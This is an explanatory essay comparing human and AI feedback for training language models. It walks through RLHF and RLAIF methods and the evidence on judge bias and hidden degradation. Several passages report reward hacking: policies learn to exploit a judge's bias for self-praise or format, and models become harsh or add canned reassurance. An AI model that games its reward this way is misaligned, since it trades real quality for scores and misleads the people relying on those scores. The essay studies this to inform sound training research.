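# Whether AI feedback in place of human feedback costs language models qualities that benchmarks miss

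## How human and AI feedback train a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which gives it a command of language but little tendency to do what a user asks. They then train it further on judgements of its answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or human feedback for short, when people make the judgements, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), or AI feedback, when another language model makes them.

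Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and AI judgements have replaced some of them. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reports that model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones as examples to imitate, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The balance of human and AI preference data used to train the newest models is unknown.

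People disagree about whether replacing human feedback with AI feedback harms language models. Some think AI judgements are close enough to human ones to use in training. Others argue that AI judges reward polish over correctness, so models get better at looking good while some of their abilities decline. A third group accepts that the decline is real but says human feedback causes it too. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because standard tests may not show such a decline and partly because people measure it against different baselines. Both difficulties stem from how the training works.

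### The training sequence

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the training sequence that much later work follows. They applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 model and called the result InstructGPT.

The sequence begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote the examples, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. Training minimises the loss

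$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the example answer, $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ the collection of such pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that answer. The loss falls as the example answers become more probable.

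Next the fine-tuned model answers each prompt more than once, and a labeller marks the better answer. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers at a time, which produces pairs quickly because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. People generally find it easier to compare answers than to write a good one. But as Lambert notes, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

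Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than labellers could supply, so developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The usual basis is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the chance that a labeller prefers one answer depend on the difference between the two rewards, and the reward model learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pref}}}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

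Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is the collection of labelled pairs, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$. The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

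The formula uses only the differences between scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), concludes that pairwise labels therefore cannot determine an absolute level of quality, since adding ten points to every answer's score would fit the labels equally well. Reward models also predict labellers' choices only roughly. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, the models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another in about 73% of cases.

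In the last step the model under training, known as the policy, answers a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

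where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ the fine-tuned model from which it started, and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of prompts. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away.

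The penalty is there because the reward is only a proxy for the quality people want. Without the penalty, the policy could shift towards strange answers, unlike any that a labeller saw, that the reward model happens to score too highly. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it is the same for a move towards better answers as for an equally large move towards answers that merely score well.

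Liu and colleagues show that, for a fixed reward, the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the lower-scoring one by about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and by about 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut, uses this formula to train the policy directly from the labelled pairs, with no separate reward model.

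### Where an AI judge replaces the person

Even with human feedback, no person reads the answers while the policy learns from them in the last step. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Constitutional AI* that the reward in RLHF already comes from a model. Their method combined AI labels for harmlessness with human labels for helpfulness. AI feedback therefore changes the labels used to train that model.

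In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) simply replaced the human labeller with a language model. They gave this judge a text and two candidate summaries and asked which summary was better. They recorded the probabilities it assigned to the replies "1" and "2", then asked again with the summaries in reverse order and averaged the results, because judges tend to favour one position. The averaged probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, served as the label. As with human feedback, they then fitted a reward model to the labels and trained a policy against it.

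They also tried a more direct method, in which the judge rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, and then rescaled. Rubric-based training works the same way, with a judge scoring answers against a written list of criteria.

Training a reward model on a judge's labels and having the judge score answers directly can produce different errors. The reward model learns from answers the policy gave at the start, and it becomes less reliable as the policy's answers change. A judge that scores directly doesn't depend on those early answers, but its mistakes enter the reward at every step. With a reward model, the judge's mistakes reach the policy only to the extent that the reward model has learned them, but the reward model also adds its own.

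Language models can also replace people at other stages of training. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) distinguish the teacher, which writes example answers for fine-tuning, from the critic, which labels preferences, and the evaluator, which scores the finished model. The dispute over AI feedback is about the critic, but changes in the other roles can distort the evidence. Popular open models had been trained on example answers from GPT-3.5 and then on preferences from the stronger GPT-4, and the second stage seemed to help a great deal. When Sharma and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same base models on GPT-4's answers, without reinforcement learning, the results matched or beat those of the two-stage version.

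### Quality, bias and noise in a judge's score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three parts. In slightly simpler notation,

$$J(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the score, $q$ the true quality of the answer, $b$ the judge's bias (a systematic error that depends on features such as length, tone or layout) and $\varepsilon$ random noise, which changes from one reading to the next.

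Suppose answer A has a quality of 7 and gets no bonus for style, while answer B has a quality of 6 but gets a bonus of 2 for its confident tone. Leaving noise aside, the judge gives A a score of 7 and B a score of 8. If these scores serve as the reward and $\beta$ is 1, training multiplies the odds of B over A by 2.7. If the judge had scored quality alone, training would have cut those odds to about a third. As the policy moves from answers like A to answers like B, its score rises by a point while its quality falls by a point.

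Noise can sometimes reverse a judge's choice, but it averages out over many answers, while bias does not. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which a judge scores answers from 1 to 10. They had five models answer the questions and then score one another and themselves. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest average score across all five judges but tied for first under its own scoring. With one answer per question and one judge, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's score. Adding judges would have reduced that part of the variance, but adding questions would not. Even with a panel of judges, a bias that all of them share stays in their average and looks like quality.

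Even a small bias in a judge can harm training if it raises the scores of answers with some feature that the policy can learn to produce. A judge that gave every answer one extra point would do no harm, because the extra point cancels when answers are compared.

The same sum describes a human labeller, who may also be tired, hurried or easily impressed by a confident tone. Replacing people with an AI judge swaps one set of biases for another, and much of the dispute is about which set does more damage once a model has been trained on the judge's ratings.

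### Hidden degradation and three comparisons

Hidden degradation occurs when a model gets worse in some way that the benchmarks in use do not detect. In the example above, a benchmark scored by the same judge would show the move from A to B as an improvement.

Wang and colleagues deliberately produced a case of this. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow instructions and added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer contained self-praise. On a strict test of instruction-following, the model scored 23.7, compared with 31.7 before reinforcement learning and 33.3 for a copy trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, it scored 10.5, slightly above both the original model (10.3) and the copy (8.5), so Arena-Hard alone would not have revealed the damage. A bonus for a particular format, however, did lower the Arena-Hard score, to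 7.0.

A fall also needs a baseline, and the literature uses several that are easy to confuse.

Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning shows what the training improved or made worse. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's training had lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation relative to GPT-3, and called the loss an "alignment tax". They removed much of it by mixing ordinary text back into the training. All the feedback came from humans, so a loss of this sort is not evidence against AI judges in particular.

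Comparing the policy with an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved during the same run, shows whether training went on too long. Wang and colleagues added a bias to eight runs, and in six of them the policy learned to exploit it, after 68 to 478 steps. From then on, the proxy reward kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. This is called over-optimisation, and it can also happen with a reward model trained on human labels.

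Testing whether AI feedback can replace human feedback requires comparing a model trained on each, with the same starting point, prompts and training method, so that only the source of the feedback differs. Lee and colleagues ran such a comparison. Human raters preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to the SFT model's 71% of the time, which shows that the training worked but not whether human labels would have worked better. When raters compared the AI-feedback model directly with the human-feedback model, they preferred each half the time. This tie could mean that neither model lost anything or that both lost the same thing.

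The choice of baseline can determine whether a training method appears to help or harm a model. When Wang and colleagues trained their model on medical questions with a bonus for certain words, its score on HealthBench, a medical test, rose from 42.8 to 44.4. But the same model trained without the bonus reached 47.4, so the bonus removed more than half of the possible gain.

### Kinds of benchmark

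The oldest kind of benchmark has an answer key. A program compares the model's output with a stored answer, or runs the code that the model wrote, so style doesn't change the score unless it affects the check. These benchmarks miss much of what people use models for. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering, the tasks that best suit an answer key, made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

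For open-ended tasks, many developers rely on comparisons scored by a judge. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with an older model's answers. The system's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. Sharma and colleagues used the same model as critic in training and as evaluator in AlpacaEval, and acknowledged that the result essentially measures how well a system fits that model's preferences.

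Judges also mark single answers right or wrong, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that their errors shift the result predictably there too. If a judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, a model that is right half the time will score 60% and one that is right 90% of the time will score 84%, so a real gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. Evaluators can correct the score by having people label a sample of the answers and estimating the judge's two error rates from it.

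The remaining kind of benchmark collects human votes. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare two models' answers side by side and vote for one or declare a tie. Researchers also pay raters to make such comparisons under instructions. A vote shows only how two answers compare, and some questions call for a satisfaction rate, the share of answers that meet a fixed standard when raters judge each separately. Lee and colleagues' raters ranked summaries against one another but judged the harmlessness of each answer separately, because many answers were equally safe.

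## The case that AI feedback can replace human feedback

The case for AI feedback holds if AI labels, even from a biased judge, train a model about as well as the human labels developers can afford. Supporters argue that AI labels are cheap and consistent, that developers can easily steer them with written principles, and that people like the resulting models as much as those trained on human labels.

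### Cost and consistency

AI labels were already much cheaper than human labels in 2023. Lee and colleagues estimated that a preference label from GPT-4 cost about 6 cents, including a second reading with the answers in reverse order. A commercial annotation service would have charged about 67 cents for a person to read a post and two summaries. The estimate left out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labelling.

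The price gap has since grown. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human-labelled example costs $1.30, while an AI-labelled one costs about 1 cent for dialogue and 2 cents for summaries. The AI prices cover writing the prompt and both answers, and 32 separate comparisons by the judge. At those rates, the budget for 1,000 human-labelled dialogues would pay for about 127,000 AI-labelled ones, and a developer can relabel a whole dataset whenever the goal changes.

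Across the 32 comparisons, an average of 91.9% of the judge's votes on a pair of dialogue answers matched its majority verdict, as did 88.1% of its votes on a pair of summaries. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI preference data as low in noise and high in bias. Averaging doesn't remove bias, so consistency helps only where the judge's preferences are close to what people want. Repeated judgments may not bring them closer. When Lee and colleagues had their judge reason through each pair 16 times and averaged the results, its agreement with people fell from 78.0% to as low as 72.8%. They suspected that the judge reasoned less well because this method required sampling its responses more randomly.

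### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues, who developed Constitutional AI at Anthropic, argued that a short list of written principles is easier to understand than tens of thousands of human labels, which nobody can read and make sense of as a whole. They also wanted to correct a fault in their earlier work, where the model had learned to give canned refusals because crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. To correct this with human feedback, they would have had to collect new labels.

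Bai and colleagues started with a model that had received human feedback for helpfulness only, so it often complied with harmful requests. They gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, about 42,000 of them written by people. The model answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time against a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

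For the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge then answered a multiple-choice question about which was better according to one of the principles. Under one principle, the better answer was the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for the two options became the label. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave nearly every verdict a probability close to 100%, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by keeping the probabilities between 40% and 60%.

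"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes a single reward model trained on about 183,000 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. People still supplied more than two-fifths of these labels and all the feedback used to train the starting model.

Crowdworkers then held conversations in which two models replied at each turn, and chose the better reply. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with AI feedback were more harmless than those trained on human labels alone. However, the comparison was not matched. Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, but had not given that instruction to the people who supplied the training labels. The crowdworkers were therefore penalising the human-feedback models for evasiveness that the earlier labellers had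 probably rewarded. Also, only the AI-feedback models had first been trained on the rewritten answers.

The experiment supports the claim that developers can change a model's behaviour by changing a written instruction. It also produced an early case of over-optimisation, in which models trained for too long became harsh towards the user or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and judged informally that this helped.

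### The matched comparison by Lee and colleagues

Lee and colleagues tested the substitution directly. They trained the Extra-Small version of Google's PaLM 2 on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. People had already labelled pairs of answers for each task, about 92,000 pairs for summaries and more than 40,000 for each kind of dialogue. One reward model learned from those labels, and the other learned from labels that PaLM 2 Large gave to the same pairs. Both reward models were also Extra-Small, and the reinforcement learning that followed was the same for both policies. The setups differed slightly for summaries, where the two reward models started from different versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small because each was slightly more accurate that way.

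Position bias was a serious problem for small judges. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, while PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so for 56%. Averaging the judge's preferences across both orders turns these contradictory verdicts into labels close to 50–50, which give the reward model little information but also introduce little error.

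Three human raters assessed the results for each of about 2,000 test inputs. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they ranked the models' answers from best to worst. The figures in brackets are estimates of what the results would have been if the answers had been equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to SFT | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human feedback preferred to SFT | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
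| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

No difference between AI and human feedback in the unadjusted figures was statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the SFT model. Here the advantage of AI feedback was significant.

To adjust for length, Lee and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted a rater's choice from the ratio of the two answers' lengths, then used it to predict the choice between answers of equal length. Training on AI feedback and training on human feedback lengthened summaries by almost the same amount, to 164 and 161 characters respectively, from the SFT model's 132. The adjustment removes more than half of each trained policy's lead over the SFT model on summaries. Raters may have been rewarding length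 itself or the extra information in longer summaries.

A small judge also worked. When PaLM 2 Extra-Small supplied the labels, raters preferred the trained model's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time. When it scored answers directly during training, raters preferred the trained model 74% of the time for summaries and 66% for helpful dialogue. In the dialogue experiment, the policy improved even though it started as a copy of the judge.

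### How much the tie shows

The raters could not declare a tie, so a 50% win rate could mean more than one thing. Lee and colleagues noticed that the two policies often wrote similar summaries, and raters forced to choose between near-identical texts would have picked each policy about half the time. Suppose that 80% of pairs were indistinguishable and that the AI-feedback model lost 60% of the rest. Its overall win rate would be 48%, which is as close to 50% as the 52% that Lee and colleagues could not distinguish from an even split.

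The tasks were also easy to judge, because a rater can spot most errors in a two-sentence summary by comparing it with the post. None of them required a long chain of reasoning, working code or specialist knowledge, so the experiment could not have revealed a loss in any of these.

Two steps before the human rating may have made the policies look more alike, or better, than they were. Lee and colleagues chose the final version of each policy by having a language model compare the answers of four high-scoring checkpoints with the SFT model's, and by looking at about a dozen examples themselves, so an AI judge helped select the human-feedback policy too. They also found that both policies had begun to end summaries with extra full stops and spaces, possibly because the reward models scored them higher, and removed some of them so that raters would concentrate on the content. That was reasonable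 for a study of content, but it hid a small degradation from the people judging quality.

Lee and colleagues read the summaries and saw differences that don't fit the idea that AI feedback makes writing more polished but less accurate. The AI-feedback model was sometimes less fluent, writing run-on sentences and ending several summaries by asking how to get over something when the post had raised no such question. The human-feedback model sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age of 20 for an author who had not mentioned one. But the pattern may not be real. In one example they print, the AI-feedback summary gives the price of a computer as 7,000kr, when the post gives 5,000kr for the computer and about 2,000kr for a separate monitor. Annotators also ranked 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which model had written which, and their rankings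 showed no significant difference between the models.

The harmlessness result is the clearest win for AI feedback, but the harmless rate doesn't measure helpfulness. An assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless but useless, as Bai and colleagues point out, yet its harmless rate would be 100%.

### Agreement between judges and people

Lee and colleagues also argued that their judge performed well by human standards. Its choices between summaries matched the human labels 78.0% of the time, and they quoted an earlier estimate of 73–77% for agreement among human annotators on the same dataset. The two figures are not comparable, because Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident, while the human estimate refers to the dataset in general. People disagree most about close pairs. If two people agreed on 90% of clear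 pairs and 60% of close ones, they would agree on 75% of a dataset with equal numbers of each. A judge that matched the human labels on 78% of the clear pairs would then be well below the 90% agreement between people on those pairs.

The helpful dialogue data allow a fairer comparison because Lee and colleagues did not filter those pairs by confidence. The AI judge matched the human label 69.1% of the time with its best prompt. Banerjee and colleagues cite 63% agreement between annotators on Anthropic's helpfulness data. An AI judge can match one person's labels more often than another person does because the second person's choices are also noisy.

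A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that all pairs are equally hard, and that each person picks the answer most people would pick with probability $p$. Two people then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 63% when $p$ is about 0.755. If a judge picks the majority's answer with probability $q$, and its errors are unrelated to any one person's, it matches an individual with probability

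$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

which equals 69.1% when $q$ is about 0.87. On these assumptions the judge would be a better guide to majority opinion than a single annotator. But its errors on the other 13% of pairs may well follow a pattern that a policy can learn, whereas many of the annotators' errors would cancel out.

In a small test by Banerjee and colleagues, two of the researchers and an AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, each assessed the same 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time. With so few comparisons, these results show only that the judge agreed with the researchers roughly as often as they agreed with each other.

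Agreement with people also depends on how developers prompt the AI judge. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 405B on 1,000 examples from the same families of data. When the model compared two answers, it agreed with people 72.8% of the time on summaries, 68.1% on helpfulness and 60.3% on harmlessness. When it scored each answer separately, agreement rose to 79.3%, 74.3% and 81.6%.

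How closely AI labels match human labels doesn't reliably predict how good the trained model will be. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a reward model trained on human labels correctly predicted held-out human preferences between summaries 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for one trained on AI labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. Yet raters liked the resulting policies equally. They also trained two AI-feedback policies that differed only in the prompt given to the judge, and raters preferred the policy with the less accurate reward model 59% of the time. This helps the case for AI feedback, since labels can match human choices less closely and still train an equally popular model. It also means that developers can't show a judge is safe to train on by measuring how often it agrees with people.

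### Comparisons since 2024

No later study appears to have repeated Lee and colleagues' matched comparison with human raters. Recent work provides two partial substitutes.

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI data at equal cost by training three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. Most of the gain from AI data came within the first few hundred dollars. On helpfulness, human data became competitive only at $13,000, the price of 10,000 examples, when it overtook the best result from AI data for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never overtook AI data's best result. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best win rate against reference summaries was 72% with AI data and 59% with human data.

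These results support AI feedback on a limited budget, but they don't isolate the effect of the labels. The AI and human datasets contained different prompts and answers, and another language model scored the results, which may have favoured models trained on an AI judge's preferences. More AI data did not always help. When Banerjee and colleagues raised spending on AI data to $1,000, the helpfulness win rate of one model, Olmo 3 7B, fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

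The study also shows how much the quality of "human feedback" can vary. All three models scored lower on helpfulness after training on a dataset that infers preferences from Reddit votes. Lee and colleagues had used the same dataset and, after correcting for length, found that neither human nor AI feedback gave a meaningful gain over the SFT model. Comparing AI feedback with poor human labels can make it look better than it is.

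Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, did without human preference labels altogether. Before training, GPT-5 wrote a weighted list of criteria for each prompt, and another model turned explicit requirements, such as a word limit, into small programs. During training a judge marked every criterion as met, partly met or not met, and also gave the answer an overall mark. Where a prompt had requirements that a program could check, the reward was

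$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

where $s_r$ is the weighted score on the criteria, $s_c$ the share of programs that the answer passed, $s_g$ the overall mark, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ the weight of the overall mark. Otherwise the reward used only the criteria and the overall mark.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the written criteria alone raised its score on WritingBench, a writing test that GPT-4.1 marks, by 7.5 points, compared with 2.8 points for training on the overall mark alone. The programs also caught errors that the judge missed. On 100 prompts with checkable requirements, the reward ranked a fully compliant answer first in 69.5% of cases with the programs and 48.0% without them.

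Weng and colleagues added a blinded human check because one AI judge had supplied most of the reward and another had marked several of the tests. Three annotators compared the 7-billion-parameter model's answers before and after training on 150 prompts. By majority vote, they preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% of cases and the original's in 8.7%, and called the remaining 40.7% ties. Four AI judges preferred the trained model's answer in 63.3% of cases and the original's in 13.3%. Both groups favored the trained model, but people more often saw no clear difference.

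The annotators were not experts, and Weng and colleagues treat the exercise as a sanity check. More importantly, the comparison was with the model before training, not with one trained on human feedback. The closest they came to that comparison was training a model with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model based on preference data curated by people and AI together. That model scored 58.7 on WritingBench, almost the same as the 59.3 achieved with the full AI reward. It did worse mainly on instruction-following tests, where the programs help most.

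Weng and colleagues also checked whether training on AI judgements of writing and advice made models worse at other tasks. It did little or no damage, at least on tests with an answer key. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model trained with the same kind of reward, went from 96.4 to 96.6 on a test of school mathematics, from 80.7 to 81.3 on a mathematics competition and from 62.8 to 62.1 on graduate-level science questions. A second large model improved on all three.

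### What developers do now

Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* that it uses AI feedback partly because human review takes time and resources, and that it uses the written principles at two points in training. Weng and colleagues cite 2026 technical reports from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Xiaomi as evidence that large-scale training also relies on rubrics, model-written judgements and programs. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert argues that synthetic data became useful for this kind of training only when models as capable as GPT-4 arrived.

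Some projects build their training data with almost no human involvement. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning dataset assembled without human annotators. It contains 1.25 million prompts, with reference answers from models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. People still ranked answers to test the reward model.

Manning describes a more common arrangement, in which AI provides most of the labels and people handle hard or sensitive cases. Simply pooling the two kinds of label has not worked well. In Lee and colleagues' test, combined feedback beat the SFT model 71% of the time and human feedback alone beat it 74% of the time, but the difference was not significant. Banerjee and colleagues found that mixtures usually did worse than the better of the two sources. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026)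 proposes using human labels to correct for bias in the AI labels, and reports better results than from a plain mixture.

Lee and colleagues wrote that the gold standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment should be human experts who assign preferences under strict policies. But in a 2025 project cited by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o decided whether medical answers were correct, and its verdicts served as the reward.

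## The case that AI feedback rewards polish over correctness

Anyone can see whether an answer is detailed, orderly and fluent, but a judge has to know the subject or work through the problem to tell whether it is correct. Critics of AI feedback argue that AI judges therefore reward good form more reliably than correctness, and that training on their labels improves the form of answers while making them less correct.

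Unlike random mistakes by the judge, a bias towards detail could have this effect, because every extra statement in an answer is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model gets each statement right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. An answer with three statements will then be free of errors 86% of the time, and one with ten only 60% of the time. A model that learned to say more would know as much as before, but fewer of its answers would be wholly correct.

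Reward models tend to choose wrong answers more often when those answers are more polished. RM-Bench tests reward models on pairs of answers that may differ by a single word that introduces a factual error, and it varies the answers' style separately. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results for nine earlier open reward models. When the two answers were equally polished, these models preferred the correct one 71–80% of the time. When the wrong answer was more polished, that fell to 42–63%, with four of the nine below 50%. However, several of these models were trained on a mixture of human and AI labels, so the result doesn't show that AI labels caused the problem.

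### Tencent's experiment

The best-known evidence that this weakness carries over into trained models comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) started with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that they had trained further on Chinese and English text and then fine-tuned on answers from GPT models. They collected 18,500 prompts and nine answers to each. One came from the starting model, four from similar models and four from others, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4.

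GPT-3.5 supplied the preference labels. It read two answers, wrote an explanation and scored each answer from 1 to 10, then did the same with the answers in reverse order. The answer with the higher average score became the preferred one. Li and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train the policy.

They also had people check 500 labelled pairs from each main category of prompt. Leaving out ties, the labels were right for 78% of pairs on open questions, 56% on maths, 48% on multiple-choice questions, and 57% on a mixed group of reasoning, reading comprehension and summary tasks. Random guessing would have scored 50%. Li and colleagues suggested that the errors arose because GPT-3.5 couldn't answer some of the questions correctly and often failed to solve the problem before comparing the answers. Instead, it tended to give higher scores to more detailed and stylistically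 appealing answers.

The reward model correctly predicted 85% of the labels on pairs it had not seen in training, which it could not have done if the labels had been mostly noise. GPT-3.5 may also have favored detailed answers partly because Li and colleagues told it to rate the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of each answer.

To test the trained model, they wrote 240 Chinese prompts, 20 in each of 12 categories. About 20 outside annotators assessed the answers without knowing which model had written them or what the test was for. Three annotators voted on each result, and a fourth checked it. The annotators recorded which of two answers they preferred and whether each answer was satisfactory on its own, meaning honest, harmless and effective in helping the user.

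By the middle of training, the win rate over the starting model had risen to 58.13%, while the satisfaction rate had fallen from 62.92% to 58.33%. Late in training, the win rate had fallen to 54.37% and the satisfaction rate to 54.58%.

Li and colleagues read the answers and found that most of the winning ones were better presented versions of answers that were already satisfactory. One prompt asked for the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip. Both models answered $28.75, but the trained model also showed how it calculated the tip, and it won the comparison.

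In other cases the added detail was wrong. One prompt quoted a line from the *Classic of Poetry*, an ancient Chinese anthology, and asked for the next line. The starting model gave the line and stopped, which satisfied the annotators. The trained model went on to quote many more verses and added a paragraph of commentary. The annotators marked its answer unsatisfactory because the description of the poem was inaccurate. For example, the commentary described the line in the prompt as the poem's opening, but the poem opens with ospreys calling on a river islet.

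### How much the fall in satisfaction shows

The drop from 62.92% to 58.33% is a net loss of 11 satisfactory answers out of 240, small enough that chance could account for much of it. The steady decline from early to late training makes chance less likely, and by the end the loss had reached 20 answers.

By the middle of training, the number of satisfactory answers had fallen by a total of 13 across six categories. It had risen by one each in general knowledge and safety, and had not changed in the other four categories.

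| Category | Satisfaction before training | Satisfaction mid-training | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 80% | 65% | 57.5% |
| Extraction | 70% | 55% | 42.5% |
| Reasoning | 40% | 30% | 52.5% |
| Rewriting | 35% | 25% | 47.5% |
| Summaries | 80% | 70% | 40.0% |
| Multiple choice | 60% | 55% | 62.5% |

Annotators preferred the starting model in extraction, rewriting and summaries, which account for seven of the 13 satisfactory answers lost after training. Their preferences matched the decline in those tasks, but the overall win rate hid it because the trained model did so well elsewhere. The trained model won 85% of comparisons on open questions, although 95% of answers were satisfactory both before and after training. Classification, reasoning and multiple choice were the only tasks where annotators preferred the trained model's answers but found fewer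 of them satisfactory.

The losses also don't closely follow the judge's errors. Open questions, where the labels were most accurate, showed no loss, as the critics would expect. But maths showed no loss either, though nearly half its labels were wrong. Satisfaction with maths answers stayed at 25%, and the model's score on GSM8K, a school maths test, rose somewhat during training.

Li and colleagues did find a decline on standard benchmarks. After 360 training steps, the model's average score had fallen from 47.26 to 39.42 across GSM8K, HumanEval (which runs code that the model has written) and two exams covering many subjects, C-Eval in Chinese and MMLU in English. A developer would have needed these benchmarks to see that something was wrong, because the win rate alone suggested that the model had improved.

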